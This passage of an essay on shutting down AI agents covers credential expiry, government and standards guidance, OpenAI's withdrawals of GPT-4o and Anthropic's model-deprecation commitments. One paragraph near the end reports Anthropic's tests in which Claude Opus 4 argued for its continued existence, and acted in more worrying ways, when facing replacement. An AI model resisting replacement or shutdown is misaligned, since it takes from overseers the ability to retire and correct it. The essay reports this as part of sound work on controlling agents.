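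The 1989 paper describes a similar arrangement for widely used files that rarely change. The server regularly extends the leases on all of these files without waiting for requests. When a file has to change, the server leaves it out of the next extension and waits for the old lease to run out. A supervisor could end an agent's access in the same way, without needing a response from the agent.

This arrangement has drawbacks. If the supervisor breaks down, useful agents lose their access along with finished ones. An agent may also lose access halfway through a job, so it should save its progress often. An agent without access can't tidy up the archive, so the supervisor needs its own access to do that.

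An expired credential also cuts off only the access it gave. Any process that needs no credential keeps running, and any other account the agent created stays open, so the commission still needs the checklist.

### Current guidance

Australia has one of the more direct rules. The Australian Government's *Decommission* requires government agencies to securely decommission an AI system's computing resources, including by shutting down individual agents. It is part of an addendum on agents that the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced in June. In the introduction, the government warns that if agencies are slow to do this, agents may keep their access and act in unintended ways.

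The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies warn about secret keys that organizations never change or that several agents share, because attackers can steal them. A shared key is also awkward to revoke when one agent has finished but others still use it. The agencies also criticize systems that check an agent's permissions only at startup, since an attacker can exploit an out-of-date approval. If a system checks permissions at every use, withdrawing them from a finished agent takes effect at once.

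Technical standards are less advanced. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) sets out an agenda for identifying and authorizing agents. According to SecurityInformed (2025), it advises companies to manage agents throughout their lives, including removing their access at the end. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks how organizations should identify and control agents that act with little supervision (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft received over 600 formal responses and that NIST's next steps were still a subject for discussion in November.

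Kochar and colleagues come closest to proposing an end condition. They define a user preference for an agent's access, integrations, scheduled jobs and entry points to disappear when it completes its task. The user would have to start or install the agent again to get more work from it. This happens only if the user asks for it, and the researchers leave open whether it should be the default. The default could matter at least as much for agents as for public bodies, because people can create agents in seconds and then forget them.

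A duty to shut agents down also has no effect until somebody decides that a task is over. An organization needs a register that lists each agent's task, end date and responsible person. President Kennedy's two-year limit on advisory committees was hard to enforce because nobody had such a register of the committees.

### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

Sometimes everybody knows that a system is due to end, but its users object. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and the company restored the model for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had become attached to the model, which was known for flattering and pleasing its users.

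OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said it had used their comments to improve the personality of two newer models and to let users adjust how ChatGPT responds. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it went ahead.

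The first withdrawal of GPT-4o was in effect a test of whether anybody would miss the model, and the protest showed clearly that people depended on it. But users can value a model that isn't good for them, and a flattering chatbot is a likely example. OpenAI still had to judge whether to preserve what people depended on.

OpenAI reported that by January only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o each day. That is weaker evidence of low demand than it sounds, because only paying subscribers had regained access, and they had to select the model instead of using the newer default. With hundreds of millions of users, 0.1 percent is also hundreds of thousands of people. Even so, the second withdrawal was better prepared than the first, since users had about two weeks' notice and OpenAI had adapted the replacement to their complaints.

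Developers can still use the retired GPT-4o in their own products, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Organizations with many users get the newest model automatically but can turn on some older ones for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

Developers have to notice the retirement date of any model their software depends on, because the software can't warn them. A day or so after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, Patel (2026) asked on a Microsoft forum, in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, whether a related model would also disappear from Microsoft's service. He wanted to switch "before my prod goes down", meaning the live system that his users relied on. A company that retires a model should therefore notify the developers using it and say which services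 the date applies to.

### What Anthropic has promised about retired models

Anthropic retires older Claude models because the cost and complexity of offering models to the public grow roughly in proportion to their number. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, the company promised to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company. It promised to do so for at least as long as it exists, so that it could make a retired model available again.

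Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences it expresses about future models. It did not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were generally neutral about its retirement and included requests that Anthropic standardise the interviews and give more support to users who valued a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and a trial support page. Claude Opus 3, which left service on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

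The company said it made these promises because users lose a model they like when it is retired, researchers can no longer study it, and, more speculatively, models might have experiences that matter morally. Storing the weights is an inexpensive precaution against all three, but it does not help users or researchers until somebody runs the model again. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models publicly available at some point.

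A stored model resembles an advisory committee that still legally exists but can't meet. It does no work and requires nothing from its sponsor, but the sponsor can bring it back. A sponsor who wants to end an agent can safely store its model as long as nobody stores working credentials with it.

### Where the comparison with public bodies holds

Agents and public bodies persist for some of the same reasons. Other people come to depend on them, they may continue by default, and whoever has the power to renew them may benefit from them. A sponsor can use similar remedies for both, such as finding a replacement before the end date and letting an outsider decide whether to renew.

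But shutting down software is much easier to reverse than closing a public body. The Flood Commission can save its agent's work, stop the agent on Friday and restart it on Monday if somebody needs it. It can therefore shut down an agent on much weaker evidence than a government would need to close an office.

Software is also easy to copy, so unlike a committee whose members have left, an agent can keep working through a second copy after its sponsor has stopped the first. The commission has to account for every copy and revoke each one's access. It should also ensure that restarting a saved copy does not restore permissions the commission has withdrawn.

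An agent has no salary, pension or next job to worry about, so it needs no closing bonus, but it may still resist closure. Anthropic reports that in fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but behaved in more worrying ways when none were available. Anthropic now tries to reduce this risk through the way it retires models, as well as through training.

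The people around an agent have careers and income to protect, even if the agent itself has no interest in continuing. A team's budget may depend on the agent it runs, and the company that supplies the model may charge by the hour. If either can renew the agent's access, the sponsor has the same problem as with an agency that can renew its favourite committee.
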